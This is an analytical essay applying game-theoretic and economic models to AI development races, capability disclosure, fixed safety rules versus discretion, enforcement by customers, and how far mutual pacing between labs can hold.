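Writing after Svensson, James and Lawler (2007) found in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* that the case against disclosure becomes considerably stronger when the central bank also acts on the economy directly. An AI regulator with the power to restrict dangerous models might likewise have less need to announce its beliefs. But a voluntary standards body lacks that power and must rely on what it publishes.

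Morris and Shin's argument is mainly a reason for such a body to check a threshold before publishing it. They report that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were making financial markets too volatile. Australia still published the figures, but waited until they were more reliable.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a different argument, in which public information does harm even though it is perfectly accurate. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its system works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

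A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working system first, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, so a team gains relatively little by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: no team knows any capability, even its own; each knows only its own; and each knows everyone's. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to two thirds of it, up to the maximum of 1. If the teams' capabilities are 1.9 and 1.7, both choose full safety and there is no disaster.

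If the two developers know each other's capabilities, the leader sees that its rival is only 0.2 behind and could overtake it by cutting safety. The leader then reduces its own safety to 0.4, the lead divided by the enmity, at which point the rival no longer benefits from overtaking it. The risk of disaster rises from zero to 60 percent.

Knowledge has the opposite effect on two weak teams that are far apart in capability. If their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent risk. If it also knows that its rival is far behind, it chooses full safety.

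The overall risk is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to five cases.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Risk if no capability is known | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
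| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 51% | 50% |

In every row, teams are safest when they don't know their own capabilities, because they can't tell whether they are weak enough to need to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that developers were effectively in this position, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now test their models throughout development, so this ignorance is no longer realistic and they can choose only between the last two columns. The effect of publishing is smaller there. It increases the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking, and reduces it when enmity is moderate and cutting safety gives a large advantage. With six teams, publishing makes almost no difference in this example.

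In this model the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck. They model two states racing for a dangerous technology and add a number *m*, the *decisiveness* of the race, which sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time at *m* = 1 and about 65 percent at *m* = 6. As *m* grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the model reduces to the earlier one.

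With enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, they find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6, and more dangerous above it. In a race that depends heavily on luck, a state gains little by cutting safety when it learns that a rival is close, but it still benefits from learning that a rival is far behind. When a small lead almost guarantees victory, the fear of a close rival outweighs that benefit. Even then the difference can be slight. In the limit, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the risk at about 49.5 percent for these values, whether knowledge is public or private.

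Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. If so, a policy of publishing capabilities could reduce risk at first and increase it later. It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI companies is now. A small lead matters little if customers switch easily and rivals catch up within months, but it could matter a great deal if a slightly better model can speed up the research that produces the next one.

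The historical examples in the article fit the model, but they are too few to test it. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted of producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. Sputnik illustrates the opposite danger, that disclosure can spur a rival on. The Soviet Union demonstrated its satellite openly in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, prioritised its own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

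The model's prediction that a state far behind will relax may also be wrong. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

### Rules, capabilities and compliance

A developer can publish the rules it has promised to follow, its models' capabilities, or its record of complying with those rules. The two arguments against publicity do not apply equally to all three.

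Morris and Shin's argument applies to rules that depend on a factual judgement, such as the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, and to published test results if they are inaccurate. It applies much less to a rule that any developer can follow without estimating anything, such as a promise to let an outside laboratory test each model before release. Compliance reports have a milder version of the problem, since an auditor that wrongly announced a breach could lead every rival to relax its safeguards at once.

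Armstrong and colleagues' argument applies only to information about capabilities. The teams in their model cannot make promises, so the model is no reason to keep rules secret. A public rule could even undo the harm done by knowing each other's capabilities. In the example with capabilities of 1.9 and 1.7, the leader expects 0.4 and its rival 0.2 when each knows the other's capability. If a common rule required both to choose full safety and both complied, they would expect 1 and 0.5. But the rival could secretly reduce its safety to just under 0.8 and win the race, for an expected payoff of almost 0.8. Both developers are better off with the rule, but only if someone checks that the weaker one is following it.

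Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements of this kind for especially dangerous races, and note that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, because each side can then make its conduct depend on the other's. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can likewise respond to each other over time, which helps explain why hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in that model.

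Other work suggests that publishing a rule can slow rivals down. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarizes *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In that model, if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its rivals should respond by slowing down too.

Developers could also publish the research behind their capabilities, which would let rivals see how far behind they are and also catch up. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if all labs published their findings immediately, they would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, because none could get ahead. But real companies publish late and hold some research back, and foreign rivals can read what they release.

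A company that follows a public rule may have to reveal its capabilities. OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra followed from its published framework, but it also revealed to competitors roughly how advanced the model was. If safeguards become stricter at each capability level, even a list of the safeguards in use reveals the level.

An auditor could examine the test results in confidence and publish only whether the developer had met the rule. Rivals would learn less about how close the race was, though they would have to trust the auditor's judgement without seeing the evidence for it.

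## Fixed rules against case-by-case judgement in theory

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a decision-maker can do better by committing to a fixed rule than by judging each case as it arises, when other people act on what they expect it to do. The argument helped win Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. It answers an obvious objection from a developer that trusts its own judgement, which is that it will know more about its new model on the day of a decision, so a promise made today seems only to rule out choices it might later have good reason to make.

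### A promise to stop that nobody believes

One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. If people were sure the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are standing, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. The government makes the best choice it has at the time and still ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. This is *time inconsistency*, in which the best plan stops being the best choice once others have acted on their expectations.

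Suppose a developer promises to stop at a dangerous capability threshold until it has strong enough safeguards. Its rival must choose first between caution and rushing, because it must schedule months of testing or turn down money tied to an early release. The payoffs are the same as in the assurance game, except that the developer would now get 5 instead of 3 from rushing alone, because it is ahead when it reaches the threshold.

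If the rival has been cautious, the developer gets 4 by stopping and 5 by continuing. If the rival has rushed, the developer gets 0 by stopping and 2 by continuing, so it continues in both cases. The rival can work this out in advance, so it expects 0 from caution and 2 from rushing. It rushes, and both end up with 2. If the developer had been unable to break its promise, the rival would have expected 4 from caution and 3 from rushing, and both would have received 4, which is 2 more than the developer gets when it is free to reconsider.

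A simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's mathematics shows where the loss comes from. Let π be the developer's later decision, *x* the rival's earlier one, and *S* the developer's payoff. When the developer comes to decide, *x* is already settled, so it chooses π to satisfy ∂*S*/∂π = 0. When it plans ahead, *x* still depends on the π that the rival expects, so the best plan satisfies ∂*S*/∂π + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/dπ) = 0. The two conditions agree only if the rival's choice doesn't depend on the π it expects, or doesn't affect the developer's payoff.

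Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even without shortsightedness, stupidity or malice. A decision-maker who takes the whole future into account still faces it, because other people have already acted on their expectations by the time the decision is made. A careful board with excellent safety advice would face the same problem.

The promise doesn't have to be perfectly binding. The rival's own payoffs have not changed, so it will still choose caution if it thinks the developer is at least 2/3 likely to stop.

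An unconditional promise can still be a mistake. If the rival would also get 5 by rushing alone, it will rush against a developer that is certain to stop, leaving that developer with 0. The developer does better to promise to stop only if the rival has been cautious. The rival then gets 4 from caution and 2 from rushing. A competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a safeguard if rivals do not match it, can work this way, but only if the developer can find out what its rivals have done.

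Fear of retaliation might also make a developer keep its word, as in the repeated game described earlier. But a developer fears retaliation least, and is most tempted to continue, when it thinks its lead is large enough to end the competition.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke one. They also wanted rules to be slow to change except in emergencies, and suggested that new monetary and tax rules take effect only after two years. By that standard, a company that can rewrite its safety framework on the day it reaches a threshold has hardly bound itself. A notice period would at least give its rivals time to respond.

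### A ceiling with freedom beneath it

A completely rigid rule wastes any useful information that only the developer has. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies this problem for a central bank that knows more than the public about the economy but is tempted to stimulate it with unexpected inflation. It finds that, under fairly general conditions, the best arrangement is a cap on inflation. The bank can choose any rate below the cap, and the cap becomes tighter as the temptation grows relative to the importance of the bank's private information.

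Their worked example also fits a developer if we relabel the variables. Let μ be the pace at which the developer proceeds with a model, where zero is the normal pace. Let θ be the pace its private test results justify, and *x* the pace its rivals expect of it. The developer wants to proceed at pace θ, but it also wants to exceed *x* by an amount *U*, which measures the temptation. Its loss is ½[(*U* + *x* − μ)² + (μ − θ)²].

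With full discretion, the developer chooses a pace of (*U* + *x* + θ)/2. Its rivals anticipate this, so *x* rises to the developer's average pace, which is *U* when θ averages zero. On average, the developer goes faster by *U* without getting ahead of expectations. A fixed pace of zero would prevent this, but it would also keep the developer from using what it learned from its tests.

The table applies the formula to a case where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The last three columns show the developer's average loss, so lower numbers are better.

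| Temptation (*U*) | Best ceiling on pace | How often the developer hits it | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the ceiling | Loss with a fixed pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Never | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 0.156 | 0.375 | 25% | 0.108 | 0.104 | 0.179 |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.224 | 0.188 | 0.237 |
| 1 | 0 | Always | 1.083 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The developer itself bears these losses, so it would choose the ceiling if it could commit to it in advance. At moderate levels of temptation, the ceiling is better than both full discretion and a fixed pace. When *U* reaches 1, the best arrangement leaves no discretion.

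A ceiling on pace is enough because the developer is tempted only to move faster than the facts justify. It never gains from surprising its rivals by moving slower, so a minimum pace would serve no purpose. OpenAI's original "medium" risk limit was similarly one-sided, since the company remained free to hold back models that met it.

In the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion*, Patrick Kehoe argued that if the central bank has no private information, society can simply tell it what to do. He also wanted the bank to announce numerical targets and explain itself to Congress whenever it missed one by more than a specified amount.

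AI companies have special knowledge of their models, and a developer that has just built the most capable model in the industry probably has both the most private information and the most to gain from using its lead. Its private information is a reason for a looser ceiling, while its potential gain is a reason for a tighter one. We can't determine from the theory which matters more for today's companies.

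Two of the model's assumptions also fit companies poorly. First, as Athey and colleagues point out, the model's central bank shares society's goals. A company that cares less than the public about harm to outsiders would set its own ceiling too high. Second, everyone can see inflation afterwards, but a company can hide its internal progress. Even for central banks, a simple cap may not always be best. Fujiwara's *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model* finds that a central bank should have both upper and lower limits that depend on past events. Outsiders would find it harder to check compliance with such changing limits.

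### Deciding the details before or after the event

Whoever sets safety requirements must also decide how much detail to settle in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a legal command as a *rule* if its content is settled before people act, and as a *standard* if a court or other authority determines its content afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a requirement to drive reasonably is a standard. For AI, a rule might ban the sale of any model that scores above 60 percent on a particular virology test, while a standard might ban the sale of unreasonably dangerous models.

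Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone must work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because the people subject to them and the authority judging compliance must work out the answer in each case. Suppose it costs 100 to find a sound threshold for a dangerous capability and 1 to check a model against it. Without a threshold, experts must examine each model from scratch at a cost of 21. The two approaches cost the same for five models, and the rule is cheaper for six or more.

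A rare event may therefore not justify the work of writing a rule. If only one model ever develops a new capability, examining that model takes less work than designing a threshold for a class of models that never appears. The argument for a standard is also stronger when a risk is poorly understood, because whoever writes a rule in advance has to guess at facts that may be clear once a case arises. A threshold based on the wrong test, like the written biology exam in the previous section, might block harmless models (which lawyers call overinclusion) and allow a dangerous one (underinclusion).

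Standards also lead to mistakes. People are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires, and under a standard they may have to guess. Competing developers must also predict each other's behaviour. A ruling issued after one developer's release comes too late for a rival that had to choose months earlier whether to be cautious or rush.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes the timing of a command from its precision. For example, a court can give a very detailed answer after the event, and a legislature can write a crude rule before it. A standard in Kaplow's sense also differs from private judgement, because the authority eventually says what the standard required, whereas a developer that relies on private judgement never has to state what was required.

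In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended that governments start with broad principles for the most capable AI systems, such as requiring the systems to be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers complied, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. Schuett and colleagues thought regulation would probably become more rule-based over time, though governments could already set specific rules for some requirements in 2024.

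Schuett and colleagues based their proposal on the assumptions that the risks were poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices were still new, and that developers were best placed to improve them. They also expected regulators to be better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They assumed that developers' incentives differed from the public interest, so they wanted close oversight from the beginning. They accepted that a more rule-based approach might be better if these assumptions were wrong.

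This view dates from 2024, and one of its assumptions has probably weakened since. By 2025, METR had found the same basic elements in many companies' frameworks, which suggests that some practices had become familiar enough to write into rules. Another assumption was that developers could cope with uncertainty about what regulators would require. They may be able to, but uncertainty about their rivals can still lead them to rush. Broad principles do little to reduce that uncertainty unless the overseers publish what they accept and reject.

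In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the outcomes, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and require companies to hire a licensed private regulator to work out how to achieve them. Governments would audit these regulators and could judge them by results. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system could affect. If two rivals hired regulators with different tests, they would share a required outcome, but each might still be unsure what the other had to do to meet it.

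### How outsiders recognise a breach

A developer that skips a safety test might face no punishment from government, but its customers could refuse to buy from it. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models this kind of enforcement with one seller and two buyers.

Suppose an AI developer saves 5 by skipping a test on a model it supplies to one of its two customers, and it earns 3 per quarter from each customer. If only the wronged customer boycotts the developer for a quarter, the developer loses 3 and still comes out ahead. If both do, it loses 6, so only a joint boycott makes it better off running the test.

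The customers may disagree about what counts as a violation. One might care mainly about leaks of its data, and the other about criminals misusing the model. If each relies on its own private criteria, neither can predict when the other will complain, and the developer can't predict when either will. A customer could announce after a release that the developer had wronged it, but the developer can't avoid a violation it can't foresee. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the customers need an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or acceptable.

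Each customer also has to be willing to act when the other is the victim. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a customer joins the boycott because staying out would convince everyone that it no longer supported the system, and the deterrent would collapse. Suppose a boycott reduces a customer's payoff by 2, and violations would otherwise reduce it by 1 in each of the next eight quarters. Joining is then worthwhile if the public classification covers more than 25% of the violations the customer cares about, even if the customer disagrees with the classification in some cases.

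In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) use the term *legal attributes* for the features that such a classification needs. The table lists the attributes they discuss and applies each to a safety threshold for help with biological weapons.

| Attribute | What it requires | Applied to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | People can apply it to cases that nobody listed in advance | It covers any model that gives a novice substantial help, not just a few named models |
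| Stability | Today's classification is a good guide to future ones | A company cannot move the threshold whenever a model is close to it |
| Prospectivity | It applies to future conduct | Developers know the threshold before they decide on a release |
| Congruence | Decisions match the announced criteria | Assessors do not make an exception for a profitable model |
| Universality | It addresses the interests of everyone whose help enforcement needs | It covers theft of the model as well as misuse, if an important customer fears theft |
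| Clarity and consistency | Correct reasoning leads to one answer | It specifies the test and the score, and no other clause contradicts them |
| Uniqueness | A single authority settles disputes | One standards body rules on borderline results |
| Impersonality and neutrality | The answer does not depend on who applies the criteria | The assessor has no financial interest in the developer or its rivals |
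| Public reasoning | Others can follow the reasons for a decision | The standards body explains why a model passed or failed |
| Openness | Affected parties can present their own evidence | A developer can argue that a test overstates the danger, and a customer that it misses one |

Private judgement lacks most of these attributes. A developer that has tested a model carefully and found it safe will release it, but so will one that has found a serious danger and decided to take the risk. Outsiders cannot tell the two releases apart, and they cannot identify a breach because the developer has never said what would count as one. Customers therefore don't know whether to boycott, and rivals don't know whether the developer has abandoned caution.

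However, the classification doesn't have to be a fixed number. Hadfield and Weingast's account includes the common law, in which judges decide individual cases and people use past decisions to predict future ones. A standards body that judged each model separately could meet the same requirements if people could predict its next decision from its published reasons. Their theory is therefore an argument against secret criteria, but it allows public judgement in individual cases.

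Hadfield and Weingast's model also has limits as a guide to what would happen among AI companies. They prove that this form of enforcement can sustain itself but don't explain how it would begin. Parts of their case for neutrality and openness are conjectures that go beyond the formal model. Universality is also a weaker requirement than it sounds, because the classification needs to serve only those whose participation is necessary. In their example, members of an elite could enforce rules that protected the elite and ignored peasants. Similarly, large customers could enforce a threshold that protected them from data leaks but did little for the public.

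### What judgement does better

Thresholds for AI can quickly become outdated. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and two colleagues for a national register of the most advanced models. The initial threshold would have been just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available, and they expected it to change as the technology advanced. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay might be reasonable for a tax rate, but in AI it could leave developers following a test that no longer measures the danger. A standards body could reduce this problem by announcing fixed dates for revising its thresholds, so that it could update them without letting a developer change one when it became inconvenient.

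Written rules also suit AI poorly because, as Hadfield and Clark point out, machine-learning systems often behave in ways their designers did not intend, and people use general-purpose models for tasks nobody tested. An engineer who notices something alarming that the rules don't list should be able to stop a release. A rule that only sets an upper limit on risk allows this, since the developer can always be more cautious than the rule requires.

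A developer that has a good reason to be less cautious is harder to accommodate. For example, it might want to give network defenders early access to a model during a major cyberattack. Athey and colleagues say that everyone accepts the need for exemptions in rare circumstances. They also describe a simple rule that a central bank could depart from if it explained why. A developer could likewise publish its reason for each exemption, though the rule would mean little if every new model qualified for one.

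Developers can also game thresholds. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules encourage box-ticking, where a company satisfies the wording and neglects the purpose. A company might train a model to score just below the limit on the test while its dangerous abilities continued to improve. If a bad result triggers an expensive pause, managers also have a reason to order fewer or easier tests. Under private judgement, a bad result doesn't automatically trigger a pause, so employees may feel freer to look for one. But managers who want to release a model can ignore bad results, and nobody outside the company will know. An outside tester that chose its own questions would make both kinds of evasion harder.

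Secrecy is sometimes useful too. Attackers could use a detailed public test to learn which dangers a developer's safeguards overlook, and developers could train their models on the questions. Rivals might also use the test to judge how advanced a model is, which carries the risks described in the previous section.

Hadfield separates what the government needs to know from what the public needs to know. Under the registration proposal, developers would tell the government in confidence about a model's size, training data, safety tests, capabilities and known risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, and the government could suspend its registration if serious dangers emerged. Customers and rivals could see whether a model was registered without seeing the sensitive evidence. But the proposal sets no safety standard, so rivals could not conclude from registration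 alone that the developer had been cautious.

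## Models of AI races: when shared restraint holds

In the assurance game, each developer chooses once and cannot respond to what the other does. Real companies can speed up or slow down at any time and can react when they see a rival do so. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do the same.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each of the two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with so far, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1 that neither firm controls. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face the same *hazard*, the rate at which disaster arrives, which may rise as that firm moves further past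 the threshold.

A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Because α is larger than β, the firms profit from advancing together, but each would profit more from advancing alone. The firms care about disaster only because they would lose profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

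When two equally capable firms pace, both move along the threshold at speed *g*. If they race, each gains capability faster by 1 − *g*, so profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but both are exposed to the hazard. The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh use the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give a permanent race the same value to the firms.

If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms do better by racing than by pacing. Either can secure at least the payoff of a joint race by racing alone, so an agreement to pace forever cannot last. A higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. That firm cannot affect its rival's capability, so it compares the hazard only with the growth it would give up itself. Above this cutoff, it gains by slowing down at least briefly, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium,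 but pacing is. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. The leader does worse by slowing down if its rival always races. Its payoff is 0.3448 per unit of its current profit if both race from the start, but 0.3396 if it slows to the threshold's speed until the rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing.

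But the same formulas give the leader 0.3699 if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up. So the leader should slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will do this is more than about 17 percent, well below the 2/3 needed in the assurance game. The leader can resume racing as soon as it sees that the rival has not slowed down, so the most it can lose is a small lead.

A leader with more to lose would race. If its rival started 0.4 behind, slowing down would yield the leader about 0.339, less than racing would, even if the rival was certain to pace later. Two level firms can also wait too long to pause. If the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold, they will pause to let safety catch up only if they are less than about 0.06 above it. A pacing rule is easiest to agree on when the leading firms are close together and have not gone far beyond what they can handle safely.

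Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain because it lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold moved at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing. However, when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing always remains an equilibrium over some range of risk, even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

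### The threat that sustains pacing

Between the cutoffs, a threat can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever once either stops. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. In the example, two level firms on the threshold each get 0.4 per unit of current profit by pacing. A firm that started racing, and whose rival noticed immediately, would get 0.3448.

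Fudenberg and Koh assume both firms can see exactly where the safety threshold is, so they can always recognise a departure. Real developers disagree about the threshold, and a company that speeds up can say its latest safety results justify doing so, unless a public rule already sets the limit and the test.

A public rule could also help the firms agree on pacing in this range of risk, since neither firm can bring it about alone. When the risk is low, they will race regardless of what they have announced.

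Companies that can coordinate may also choose something riskier than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if firms are patient enough and the hazard is in the intermediate range, both can earn more by taking turns to race than by pacing. Each waits while the other advances beyond the threshold, and the threat of a permanent race deters both from breaking the arrangement. Taking turns exposes the public to a risk that pacing would have avoided. A common rule therefore needs to limit the danger itself, because an agreement that suits all the companies may not.

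### How long a breach can stay hidden

AI companies often have more capable models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a monitoring lag *L*, the time before a new model is deployed and rivals can see it. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. The rival then races too, but the first firm keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

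Suppose the hazard is 0.9 whenever capability exceeds the threshold, and the other values are as before. The payoff from cheating is 0.345 if rivals notice immediately, and it rises towards 0.417 as the lag grows. It equals the pacing payoff of 0.4 at a lag of about 0.61, which is the maximum lag, *L\**. With a longer lag, each firm would do better by cheating, and pacing breaks down. The table applies the same formula to other hazards.

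| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds (*L\**) | Lead a cheating firm gains in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so these figures cannot be converted into months. They show that firms need to detect cheating faster when they have less to fear from a race. Below 0.5, pacing fails no matter how short the lag is. At 1 or above, a firm would not gain by racing even if its rival never found out.

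The model probably understates the problem of hidden progress in one respect. It assumes that an AI system brings in no profit and creates no danger until the firm deploys it. A firm that used a secret AI system to speed up its own research would gain more from a long lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. This would shorten the lag before rivals learn of that progress. A firm that wants to pace has a reason to accept this because it makes its rivals more willing to pace as well.

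Monitoring also costs money, and the amount needed may grow over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies these problems for two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances without being caught in time, and 1 if they race. If a country expects to be caught in time with probability *q*, its average payoff from cheating is *q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), which is no more than 2.5 when *q* is at least about 32 percent. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if a country that cheated would have about a 68 percent chance of success.

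The time available for detection shrinks during the pause because both countries continue to add computing power. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years of compliance, it would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors must then work faster to have the same chance of catching it, and in Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months for the agreement to survive. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would not agree to the pause.

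The payoffs and costs in this example are assumptions, and countries differ from companies. But any pacing rule that doesn't limit the growth of computing power has the same weakness. If developers reported on their models every six months, for example, that might be often enough in the first year but not in the third.

### Three labs that choose their speed once

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the same economist, gives a much less hopeful account of voluntary restraint. It models three labs during a *takeoff period*, which begins with a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research throughout the period. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial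 prize worth three times the rest of a lab's value. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chances of winning, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

The labs keep learning about safety, so a month of delay can reduce the total hazard. The paper calls the smallest reduction for which a lab would accept another month of delay its *hurdle*. If all three labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint value, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent a month, which is the cost of receiving their profits later. The prize would not affect the decision, because one of the labs would win it either way.

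A lab that chooses for itself counts only a third of the hazard its research creates, since the other two labs bear the rest. This triples the hurdle to 0.75 percent. A month's delay also reduces the lab's chance of winning the prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points. The racing hurdle is therefore about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

In the racing equilibrium, each lab spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the common rule, the research share falls to 0.06 percent, the period lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 6 percent. Another common rule in the paper, which may delay completion by at most a year, reduces the probability to 47 percent.

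A single lab that adopts the same limits achieves much less. Its rivals adjust their own research, as the table shows.

| Research share adopted | Rivals' research share if one lab adopts it | Probability of catastrophe if one lab adopts it | Probability of catastrophe if all three adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals slow down a little in each case, but the lone lab achieves only 27 to 30 percent of the reduction that a common rule would. Adding competitors also makes restraint harder. Two racing labs would spend 11 percent on research and face a 53 percent probability of catastrophe, while four would spend as much as the model allows.

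A voluntary pledge to keep to the common rule does not hold in this model. At a research share of 0.06 percent, another month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25 percent, far less than the 8.3 percent that a lab choosing for itself would require. By the paper's formulas, each lab gets about 1.6 times its value without the prize if all three keep the pledge, and 0.5 times if all three race. A lab that returns to a 50 percent research share while the others keep the pledge gets about 2.2 times. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so announcing the pledge in public would not be enough.

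The paper draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord of September 2026, which requires controls and audits but does not limit speed. Each lab has as much to gain from speeding up as before. Audits could still lead the labs to do more safety research, but in the model they would use part of the extra safety to go faster. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also governed their speed. The calculation leaves out other effects audits might have, such as catching a dangerous model before release.

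These numbers are illustrative. The paper assumes the 50 percent research share and then sets the importance of a head start at the value that would make labs choose that share. The hurdle of 8.3 percent therefore measures how strong the commercial incentive would have to be if labs raced this hard, and it is not evidence that they do. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month. That is still nearly seven times the hurdle under a common rule, which would reduce the probability of catastrophe to about 4 percent.

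Below a probability of about 12 percent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race. The paper cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a figure between 5 and 10 percent, but argues that the risk of development at full speed should be higher than these general estimates. Delay also helps only if safety research makes progress. Without that progress, a slower takeoff would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

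### Why the models reach different answers

The main difference is that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to a breach, while the three labs choose one research share and never revise it. A lab that breaks its pledge gets 2.2 because its rivals keep theirs. If they noticed at once and returned to racing, it would get about 0.5, less than the 1.6 from keeping the pledge. So a pledge that fails in the three-lab model could hold if the labs watched one another and could change course quickly.

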